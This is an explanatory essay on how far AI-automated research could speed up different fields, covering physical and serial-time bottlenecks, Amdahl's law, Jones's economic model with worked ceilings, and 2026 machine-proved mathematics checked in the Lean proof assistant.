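# Which technologies automated research would speed up most, and how physical bottlenecks set the order

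## Why automated research would not speed up every field equally

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the cognitive work, including choosing questions, designing tests and analysing results. It would probably speed up science and technology, but some fields much more than others, because fields differ in how they find out whether an idea is right. Once a mathematician has written a proof for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step, they can find out within a day whether it is correct. Testing whether a drug prolongs life requires giving it to patients and counting, over years, how many are still alive. A cleverer researcher might pick a better drug, but would still have to wait years for the result. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if researchers doubled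 the human lifespan within five to ten years, they might not yet know that they had done it.

By December 2026, AI systems could settle hundreds of open problems in mathematics and run some computational studies from first idea to draft paper. DeBardeleben recounts in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that in October the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. An average result took about three hours of machine thinking. In biology, AI systems proposed hypotheses, but human experts still decided which ones to test in the laboratory.

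### Speed, waiting and arrival

A field's speed-up is its new rate of progress divided by its old one. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, which raised the growth rate to some 10 to 20 times its level before 1700. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) therefore sets the threshold at a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. Much smaller speed-ups would still matter. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

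A physical bottleneck can keep a field below the tenfold bar. This is a step that needs matter, machines, living things or elapsed time, and that more thinking cannot replace. Such steps lengthen the test cycle, the time from having an idea to learning whether it works.

A laboratory can raise its throughput, the number of tests it completes in a given period, without completing any one test much sooner. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once and ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist working by hand would have needed about half a day for each experiment, so throughput rose roughly fortyfold. If the system's 43 rounds ran one after another without a break, each took about four and a half hours, so a chemist waiting for one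 particular result would have gained far less than a factor of forty.

Serial time is waiting that no number of parallel tests can shorten. If an experiment measures the effect of a treatment after three months, a thousand copies of the experiment still take three months. Hebenstreit and colleagues put this into a simple formula:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

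They apply it to an imaginary project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which cannot be shortened because biology sets their length. If AI does the cognitive work 100 times faster and the laboratory work takes as long as before, the project shrinks from 36 months to 12.2, a speed-up of about three. If robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of ten. The three fixed months, which made up 8 per cent of the original project, now make up 83 per cent. Even infinitely fast AI and robots would leave those three months, so the speed-up can never exceed 12. For a ten-year drug programme that includes five years of watching patients, the same arithmetic limits the speed-up to two.

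The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of reports on particular tasks. Seven of the eight biomedical researchers Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought the laboratory figure was too high. The ceiling depends only on the fixed share of the project, not on either factor. That share is also open to dispute, because a new method may remove the wait entirely.

A technology's "arrival" can mean a research result, a working prototype, an approved or saleable product, or wide use. For a drug, the research result might be a paper showing that a compound kills tumour cells in a dish, while a working prototype has to work when tested in patients. An approved or saleable product needs a regulator's consent or a production line, and wide use needs doctors who prescribe the drug and someone who pays for it. Years can separate each stage from the next, so a forecast that AI will cure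 some disease by a given date may be right about the research result even if the product comes a decade later. The gap is narrower for a theorem, though DeBardeleben notes that mathematicians must still review, correct and absorb what the machines produce.

### What runs short when intelligence does not

Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little. Economists use the term marginal return for what one more unit of a factor of production adds. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes to ask the same about intelligence, including how much being smarter helps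 with a given task and how soon. He then guesses that five things limit research once intelligence is plentiful.

The first limit Amodei discusses is the speed of the outside world. Bacteria in a dish grow at the same rate whoever runs the experiment. These delays add up when each experiment builds on the last, so Amodei thinks a project on the scale of a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce.

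Some fields are limited by a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Intrinsic complexity is a different obstacle, because it limits how much even good data can improve predictions. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely by about twenty.

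Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei gives the example of supersonic flight, which works technically but has had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fear. He also includes constraints that are not mistakes, since an AI system could do some things only by breaking laws or harming people, and he assumes that a well-aligned system would not want to do them.

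Physical laws are the last of these limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit of information.

These entries overlap, and Amodei himself treats slow experiments, poor data and complexity as related in biology. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a different list: selecting worthwhile questions, gaining access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and taking responsibility for decisions. He considers the objection that capable machines should also make selecting and checking easier, since both involve reasoning. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or an authority only an institution can hold. This test is more precise than either list, and it implies that a shortage of telescope time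 would be a lasting limit on automated research, while a shortage of good hypotheses would not.

### Limits that give way later

Of the five limits, only the physical laws are absolute. Several of the others restrict research more over one year than over ten. Amodei expects them to slow progress at first, but he expects intelligence to increasingly help researchers get round them. Researchers might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build instruments to collect the missing data, or help to reform the clinical trial system.

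Working around a limit often takes physical work too, though, such as building a bigger accelerator. Biologists who want to replace an animal experiment with a dish of cells must first show that the cells predict what happens in the animal, which takes more animal experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect high-quality simulations to replace many physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. DeBardeleben accepts that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they are tested in an experiment, but points out that its parameters and validation data come from measurements of the world. Simulation should therefore save more time in fields where researchers have already measured more.

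Some delays involve no physical process. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. In principle, institutions could cut most of this waiting without new instruments or discoveries, but they might not. All eight researchers in the same study rated the scientific community's capacity to assimilate new tools as at least a moderate limit on the pace of research, and six called it major or crucial.

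### Three positions

None of these authors expects all fields to advance at the same pace, but they disagree about how far the slow fields will fall behind and for how long.

MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to arguing that AI would compress many years of progress into a few in every field. They estimate that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They grant that mathematics and computational biology would speed up more than drug development or particle physics. But they argue that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones and analysing the results. People would also invest in equipment and run more experiments in parallel, and robots would later take over the work. They add that average progress across fields could reach a century's worth in a decade even if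 medicine and high-energy physics stood still. That last argument concerns only the average, so it is compatible with the laboratory sciences hardly speeding up at all.

The next position is that automated research would greatly compress timelines only in digital fields. Jones, whose model gives great weight to the slowest tasks in a project, suggests that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive. Progress might accelerate only modestly where experiments make up a large share of the work, as in drug development. Jones (2026) used AlphaFold as an example in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but finding a protein's shape is an early step in designing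 a drug, and many of the later steps are experimental.

Digital fields also face material limits. In 2026, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats this as evidence that computing power and its cost constrain even theoretical work.

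The remaining view is that fields speed up in sequence, each once it has the tools it needs from another. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) supports a version of this, in which computational fields may automate earlier and more completely because machines can already read, run and check code, proofs and datasets. Other fields would follow as robots, test platforms and autonomous laboratories (where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out) become more reliable and easier to replicate. The sequence may not include every field. DeBardeleben expects autonomous laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise specimens and procedures, and less in fields that depend on unique observations, field campaigns or very large facilities.

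If automated research compresses progress in every field, the gains should appear fairly soon in slow fields as well as fast ones, and in prototypes and products as well as papers. The other two positions, that fields speed up in a staggered sequence and that only digital fields gain much, are harder to tell apart, because under both, mathematics and software should advance quickly while the laboratory sciences lag. The mathematical results of 2026 fit either. Better evidence would come from a slow field that has just received a tool it needed. If the sequence is staggered, progress in that field should rise sharply and stay high. If only digital fields gain much, the next slow experiment will become the bottleneck and the overall rate will barely change.

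## How one slow step limits the whole of research

Hebenstreit and colleagues in effect used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to work out that their imaginary 36-month project could speed up at most twelvefold. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued for improving individual processors rather than joining many together, because programs contain steps that have to run one after another, and extra processors don't shorten those steps.

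The law applies just as well to the calendar of a research project. Suppose that a share p of the project's duration becomes a times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ a)

As a grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). If the steps that take up three quarters of the time become instant, the project takes a quarter as long. If AI does 99 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about 50 times faster, because the untouched 1 per cent now takes up about half of the remaining time. Reaching the tenfold threshold requires cutting at least 90 per cent of the original duration.

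These shares count only the time when a step holds up the project. If a biologist writes up one experiment while the cells for the next are growing, a faster write-up would not make the project finish any sooner.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same. People who get a faster computer tend to run bigger problems on it, and a laboratory with plentiful AI would probably hire different staff, buy different equipment and plan different research. The model in Jones's 2025 paper allows for part of this by letting a laboratory move money between tasks.

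### Jones's model

Jones starts from an outcome that someone wants to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and divides the research into tasks. For a cancer drug, these might include identifying a mutation, working out what the affected protein does, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, human researchers can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person would.

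The laboratory has a fixed budget, which it spreads over the tasks so as to make progress as fast as it can. How fast that is depends on how the tasks combine. Jones combines them with a generalised mean:

Rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at each task, and θ is the bottleneck parameter, which determines how much one slow task holds back the whole. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so high output at one task makes up for low output at another. At θ = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at θ = −1 the harmonic mean. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result depends only on the slowest task. Jones assumes that θ is negative.

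Most of Jones's examples use the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the numbers' reciprocals. In his San Francisco talk, he illustrated it with a laboratory that becomes infinitely productive at half of its tasks and stays at a productivity of one in the other half. The reciprocals are zero and one, which average to a half, so the laboratory's overall productivity is two.

To get a speed-up for actual research, Jones needs to know how much of the budget goes on machines. American and OECD statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending, so he takes the machine share, s, to be one third. If machines become λ times better at the tasks they already do, and the laboratory then spreads its budget afresh, the speed-up is:

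Speed-up = (1 − s × (1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

For θ = −1, b is one half, and with infinitely good machines the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − s)². If the machine share s is one third, this equals 2.25. Machines 100 times better than today's would already provide most of that gain, giving 2.04.

The ceiling of 2.25 is generous, because much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments such as centrifuges, which better software does not improve. Jones therefore also considers the case in which AI does only half of the tasks that machines do now. The share of spending that benefits then falls to one sixth, and the ceiling to 1 ÷ (5/6)², or 1.44.

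### Taking over human tasks

AI can also spread to work that people now do. If ρ is the fraction of present human tasks that stay with people, and machines become infinitely good at everything else, the ceiling for θ = −1 is:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (ρ × (1 − s))²

When AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. When it takes over 90 per cent of them, the ceiling is 225. The ceiling is inversely proportional to the square of ρ, so each halving of the work left to people quadruples it.

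The same formula gives the amount of automation needed for a tenfold speed-up. The share of spending on tasks left to people, ρ × 2/3, has to fall below 1 ÷ √10, or about 0.32, so ρ has to fall below 0.47. AI therefore has to take over more than about 53 per cent of human tasks, a threshold that Jones rounds to half. At exactly half, even infinite ability gives only a ninefold speed-up.

Past the threshold, AI's breadth matters more than its brilliance. At the threshold itself the machines would have to be infinitely productive, but Jones calculates that if AI took over 60 per cent of human tasks, machines about 100 times better than today's would be enough for a tenfold speed-up. At 80 per cent, they would need to be only about 10 times better. (These two figures also assume that machines do half of all research tasks today.)

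Automating every task is not enough by itself, though. If machines took over every human task but were no better on average than they are at their present work, progress would speed up only 2.25 times, the same as if they became infinitely good at their present tasks but took on no others. The gain is limited because Jones's starting assumptions make today's machines about four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do, and extending that advantage to the other half of research can't speed up progress tenfold.

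All these ceilings except the 1.44 assume that every machine improves, including telescopes and particle accelerators. If half of machine spending went on equipment that AI didn't improve, automating 90 per cent of human tasks would give a ceiling of about 18 instead of 225, and a tenfold speed-up would require automating about 78 per cent of human tasks. Automating half of human tasks is therefore the minimum for a tenfold speed-up in Jones's model with θ = −1, and it is probably too little for a field with expensive instruments.

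### Moving money and waiting

Jones describes Amdahl's law as a case of θ = −1, since the speed of a whole system is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. But if a third of a project becomes instant, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5, while Jones's model gives 2.25 when machines account for a third of spending. Jones's figure is higher because his model moves the money freed by automation to the remaining tasks.

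In the harmonic case, a laboratory that has spread its budget well spends on each group of tasks in proportion to the delay that group causes. Machine tasks get a third of the money and cause a third of the delay. When they become infinitely productive, that delay disappears and progress speeds up 1.5 times, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend anything on them, so it can move their money to the remaining tasks. The budget for those tasks rises from two thirds of the total to all of it, so they produce 1.5 times as much. Multiplying the two gains gives a total speedup of 2.25 times.

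For θ = −1, each of Jones's limits is the square of the corresponding limit without reallocation.

| What AI does infinitely well | Share of present spending on other tasks | Ceiling if money stays put | Ceiling if money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
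| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 3 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

The last column applies to a step that is slow because the laboratory has too few technicians or instruments, since it could hire or buy more, but not to serial time, which money cannot shorten. For a project whose slow steps are waits of this kind, the column in which money is not reallocated is a better guide, with shares of time in place of shares of spending.

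Shares of time and shares of spending can differ widely. If watching for a treatment's effects takes half of a project's duration but only a tenth of its budget, the ceiling would be 100 when calculated from spending but only 2 when calculated from time. Jones's model measures how much progress a research budget buys per year, which may be what matters most to a funder with many projects under way. Amdahl's law is more useful for a patient waiting for one particular result.

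### A cognitive field and an experimental one

If AI could do nearly everything in a field, and the tasks it could not do accounted for 1 per cent of both time and money, the ceiling on the speed-up would be 100 by Amdahl's law and 10,000 by Jones's. These are limits rather than forecasts, and they are so high that they would hardly matter. The actual speed-up would depend on how good and how cheap the AI was. Jones's two examples, pure mathematics and software design, come close to this case.

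Now suppose that physical experiments account for 60 per cent of both time and money and that AI does nothing to improve them. Even if AI did the other 40 per cent perfectly, the ceiling would be 1.7 by Amdahl's law and 2.8 by Jones's. In such a field it would hardly matter whether the AI was as capable as a good graduate student or far more capable than any human. Going from a tenfold to an infinite improvement in the cognitive work would raise the calendar speed-up only from about 1.6 to 1.7.

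Many fields mix the two kinds of work. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, gives the example of chip design, where AI has cut layout and routing from months to hours. The bottleneck has moved to the stages before and after layout, and the later stages include fabrication yield and reliability testing. The designer saves months on one stage, but the chip still can't be sold until a factory has made it.

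To place a field between these extremes, someone has to list its tasks and find out which ones AI can do. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best system scored 21 per cent. That score is old, but the method would work for other fields.

Jones warns against reading too much into the average score on such a test. A score of 98 per cent is excellent in an examination, but if the remaining 2 per cent is a faulty part in a rocket, the rocket fails. Someone has to find such errors, and if people do this, checking becomes one of the human tasks that limit the pace of research as a whole.

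### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All the worked figures so far depend on θ = −1. Jones takes this value from a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted an equation like the one above to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was negative in every field, and the median was about −1.

Ahmadpoor and Jones compared the citation impact of teams with that of their individual members. They found that a team's impact was typically near the harmonic average of its members' impact, closer to that of the weaker members than the stronger ones. Jones acknowledges that the study looked at people, but holds that the same analytic principles apply to machines.

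These estimates of θ may not apply so directly. A weaker colleague differs from a slow task because a team can give the difficult parts to whoever does them best. Also, if strong researchers save their best ideas for projects with other strong researchers, mixed teams will have less impact even when no single task is holding them back, and this selection will make θ look lower than it is.

A larger difficulty is that the data cover a narrow range. Researchers differ a good deal in ability, but not by a factor of a million. Jones's formula assumes that θ stays the same however far one input runs ahead of the others. Comparing teams cannot confirm this, and the ceiling is very sensitive to θ. If machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, the ceiling would be about 1.8 for θ = −2 and 3.4 for θ = −½. It would be 86 for θ = −0.1, and there would be no ceiling for θ = 0.

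But the higher ceilings would take far longer to reach. For θ = −0.1, machines a million times better than today's would speed up progress by a factor of about 20, well short of the ceiling of 86. So a modest error in θ would not change the forecast much for the first tenfold improvement in AI, but it would change the forecast for superintelligence a great deal.

θ may also depend on how long researchers have had to adapt. In the first year of abundant AI, a laboratory mostly does its old tasks in the old way. Over ten years it can redesign its methods so that they use more reasoning and fewer experiments, which would move θ closer to zero. A value estimated from established ways of working would then make the bottlenecks look stronger than they will eventually be.

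Jones has a second argument that does cover extreme improvements. Economists depend on regression analysis, and a computer can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, when doing it by hand would take a lifetime. Telescopes and microscopes have improved on the human eye by almost as much. Yet Jones sees no sign that economics began to progress ten times faster when statistical software arrived, and astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter and dark energy despite their telescopes.

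This covers the right range, but it is less precise than the study of teams. Jones concedes that it is hard to know how to measure the rate of progress in economics. Problems may also have become harder as researchers solved the easier ones, so better tools could have contributed a great deal even though the pace stayed roughly level. Each of these tools also improved only a narrow set of tasks. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on the paper, observes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while the share of important work done by people stayed high. New tools can create new human tasks, such as deciding what to do with all the measurements. Unlike earlier tools, AI may be able to take on many of those new tasks too.

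A third argument is that research often fails if any one part fails. A rocket with a thousand good parts and no engine will not fly. Jones correctly infers that θ is at most zero in such cases, but the example does not establish that it is as low as −1. With a geometric mean (θ = 0), a missing part also reduces output to zero, yet output can grow without limit if one part keeps improving and the others work. Showing that output has a ceiling requires evidence that improving some tasks eventually stops helping.

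The evidence therefore supports a negative θ in most fields better than it supports any particular value, and it is weakest for the extreme abilities that matter most here. Jones proposes testing this directly by defining a research goal, listing its tasks, varying the effort or ability that goes into some of them, and measuring how the result changes. Researchers could run this test with AI systems. For now, the closest evidence on machines comes from estimates of how well computing power substitutes for researchers in AI development, and these apply specifically to digital work.

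### Better experiments and larger budgets

MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that an AI that cannot speed up an experiment may still choose a better one. Jones describes research as a search in which most directions lead to little of value and a few lead to major discoveries. Exploring each direction is expensive, and an AI that has read the existing research might predict where many of them lead before anyone tries them.

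His formulas leave this out because they hold the productivity of the remaining tasks constant. If better choices make every remaining task k times as productive, the ceiling rises by a factor of k. To raise the ceiling from 2.25 to 10, each remaining task would have to yield about 4.4 times as much progress as it does now. To raise it from 4 to 10, each would have to yield 2.5 times as much.

Whether gains of that size are possible depends on how much effort a field now wastes. Choosing experiments perfectly could make experimenters up to ten times as productive if nine experiments in ten now fail and teach nothing, but at most twice as productive if half already succeed. AI might also extract more from each experiment, such as by measuring many things at once or noticing patterns in the failures. So the reply is strongest for fields that search through large numbers of candidates, if there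 is enough data to tell the good ones from the bad.

Choosing experiments better also saves calendar time when it reduces the number of rounds. A programme that needs two rounds of three-month experiments instead of eight takes six months instead of two years. But better choices can't eliminate the final round, because someone has to run the experiment that confirms the answer.

Jones's speed-ups assume a fixed budget, but in his model progress rises in direct proportion to spending. If AI makes each research dollar 2.25 times as productive, a budget 4.4 times as large would make progress ten times as fast. Jones estimates that society already gets back at least five dollars for every dollar of research, which is a reason to spend more even now. Higher returns might persuade companies and governments to do so.

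That proportionality holds only while the prices of labour and equipment stay the same. Jones defends this assumption by pointing out that research makes up only about 3 per cent of the economy. But a 4.4-fold increase would bring it to around 13 per cent, and laboratories would be bidding against one another for the same technicians and instruments. Wages and prices would rise, so each additional dollar would buy less. Robots could eventually relieve the shortage of technicians, but they have to be built first. More capital also wouldn't shorten serial time, so it helps least where each experiment has to wait for the result of the last.

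Some of the initial gain may also fade. Jones's figures apply to the moment when AI improves, before progress has changed which problems remain. If discoveries get harder over time, progress slows again as researchers use up the easier ones. Jones cites evidence that this has happened with both economic growth and Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. A field that speeds up ninefold in its first year of abundant AI could therefore be advancing considerably more slowly ten years later, even without a new physical bottleneck.

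## Mathematics: results that a computer can check

Pure mathematics comes close to Jones's extreme case, a field in which AI could do nearly all the work. Mathematicians need no specimens, patients or instruments. Proof assistants also let them test each result quickly and almost decisively. Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, was introduced in 2013 by Leo de Moura while he was at Microsoft.

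### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k : Nat, n + n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces n, which can be any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement, which follows the second colon, is that there exists (∃) a natural number k such that n + n equals 2 times k. In other words, adding a number to itself gives an even number. `:= by` then opens the proof. The second line offers n itself as the required k, and its question mark leaves one claim to prove, that n + n = 2 × n. The third line calls `omega`, a procedure that settles simple arithmetic of this kind.

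If the second line gave n + 1 instead, `omega` would fail and Lean would display an error and the claim it could not prove. Procedures such as `omega` might contain mistakes, so each has to produce a fully detailed proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. An author can also leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates that this word closes any goal, even a false one, so anyone judging a Lean proof has to check that it contains no such gaps.

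Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library in which people have already proved much of standard mathematics. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. An author can cite any of these theorems without proving it again.

### Proposing, checking and trying again

An AI system can use Lean to check its work as it searches for a proof. It proposes a proof or a single step, Lean accepts the attempt or returns an error, and the system uses the error to revise its attempt. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that worked this way and solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for each proof that Lean accepts, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof. In 2024,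 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean, taking up to three days for some of them.

The only physical input to this loop is computing: processors, memory and the electricity to run them. Renting twice as many machines allows twice as many attempts, and the test cycle is short even for enormous proofs. The largest so far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, fills about 62 gigabytes in the form that checkers read. One independent checker verified it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

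AI systems do not have to search in Lean. OpenAI's largest result of 2026 began as an ordinary mathematical argument, which a model then translated into Lean. Until recently, translation would have been a serious bottleneck. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. At that rate, the AI wrote as many lines in half an hour as one person on the Kepler project wrote in a year. This comparison overstates the AI's speed, since machine-written proofs tend to be long-winded. When the company Math Inc. formalised a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, pruning later cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But even if nine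 tenths of the Fermat code were unnecessary, the AI would still have been more than a thousand times faster than one person on the Kepler project.

### The results of 2026

Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. A smooth force sets the fluid moving from rest. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time although its energy stays finite.

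A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, they would have done about a century of continuous work in under four days. OpenAI's researchers steered the search by giving different versions of the problem to different groups, passing useful ideas between them and moving agents over from other problems. They moved those agents after nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours.

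OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the agents' output on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. The Navier–Stokes work made up a little over two fifths of that output, or about $6.5 million.

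Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October were far cheaper. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which averaged three hours per problem, costs between $100 and $1,000 for that time. The manuscripts cover 372 problems out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent.

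Twelve days later, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture holds that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction.

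On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. The proof-checking program Lean has checked the disproof.

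The Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, lie on the line where the real part is ½. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first time anyone had excluded zeros from a strip of fixed width. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that was made with Claude and contains 17 million lines of Lean.

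These results needed very different amounts of human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. So the year's hardest result still depended on an expert's time, a cognitive bottleneck that better models might remove.

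### Whether the computer checked the right theorem

Lean can check that a proof matches its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because the theorem is about positive whole numbers, while Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

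That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Buzzard found that about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

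Checking a statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. To be sure of what it proves, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have done so. He argues that the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof works. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list. It is less reassuring when an error in the definitions would make the theorem easier to prove.

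The Riemann hypothesis was a much better case for mechanical checking. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit one. The statement is two lines long, and experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published a day after the release, certified that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Lean's kernel could have a flaw, and developers had found one earlier in the year, so the communities also ran several independent checkers. There are formal proofs that two of these checkers will never accept an invalid proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

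People still have to check results that have no Lean code. OpenAI warned in its release notes, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. Errors can spread when results depend on one another. For example, the October proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Faster translation into Lean should reduce this problem, although people will still have to read the statements.

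### Understanding, refereeing and credit

A correct proof may still teach mathematicians very little. Alpöge released no paper because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Smaller proofs raise the same difficulty. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, an expert's commentary on one of OpenAI's papers, criticizes the paper for dwelling on routine preliminaries and introducing the crucial idea deep in the text without drawing attention to it, and says that the Lean proof brings no understanding.

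Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he considers that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof.

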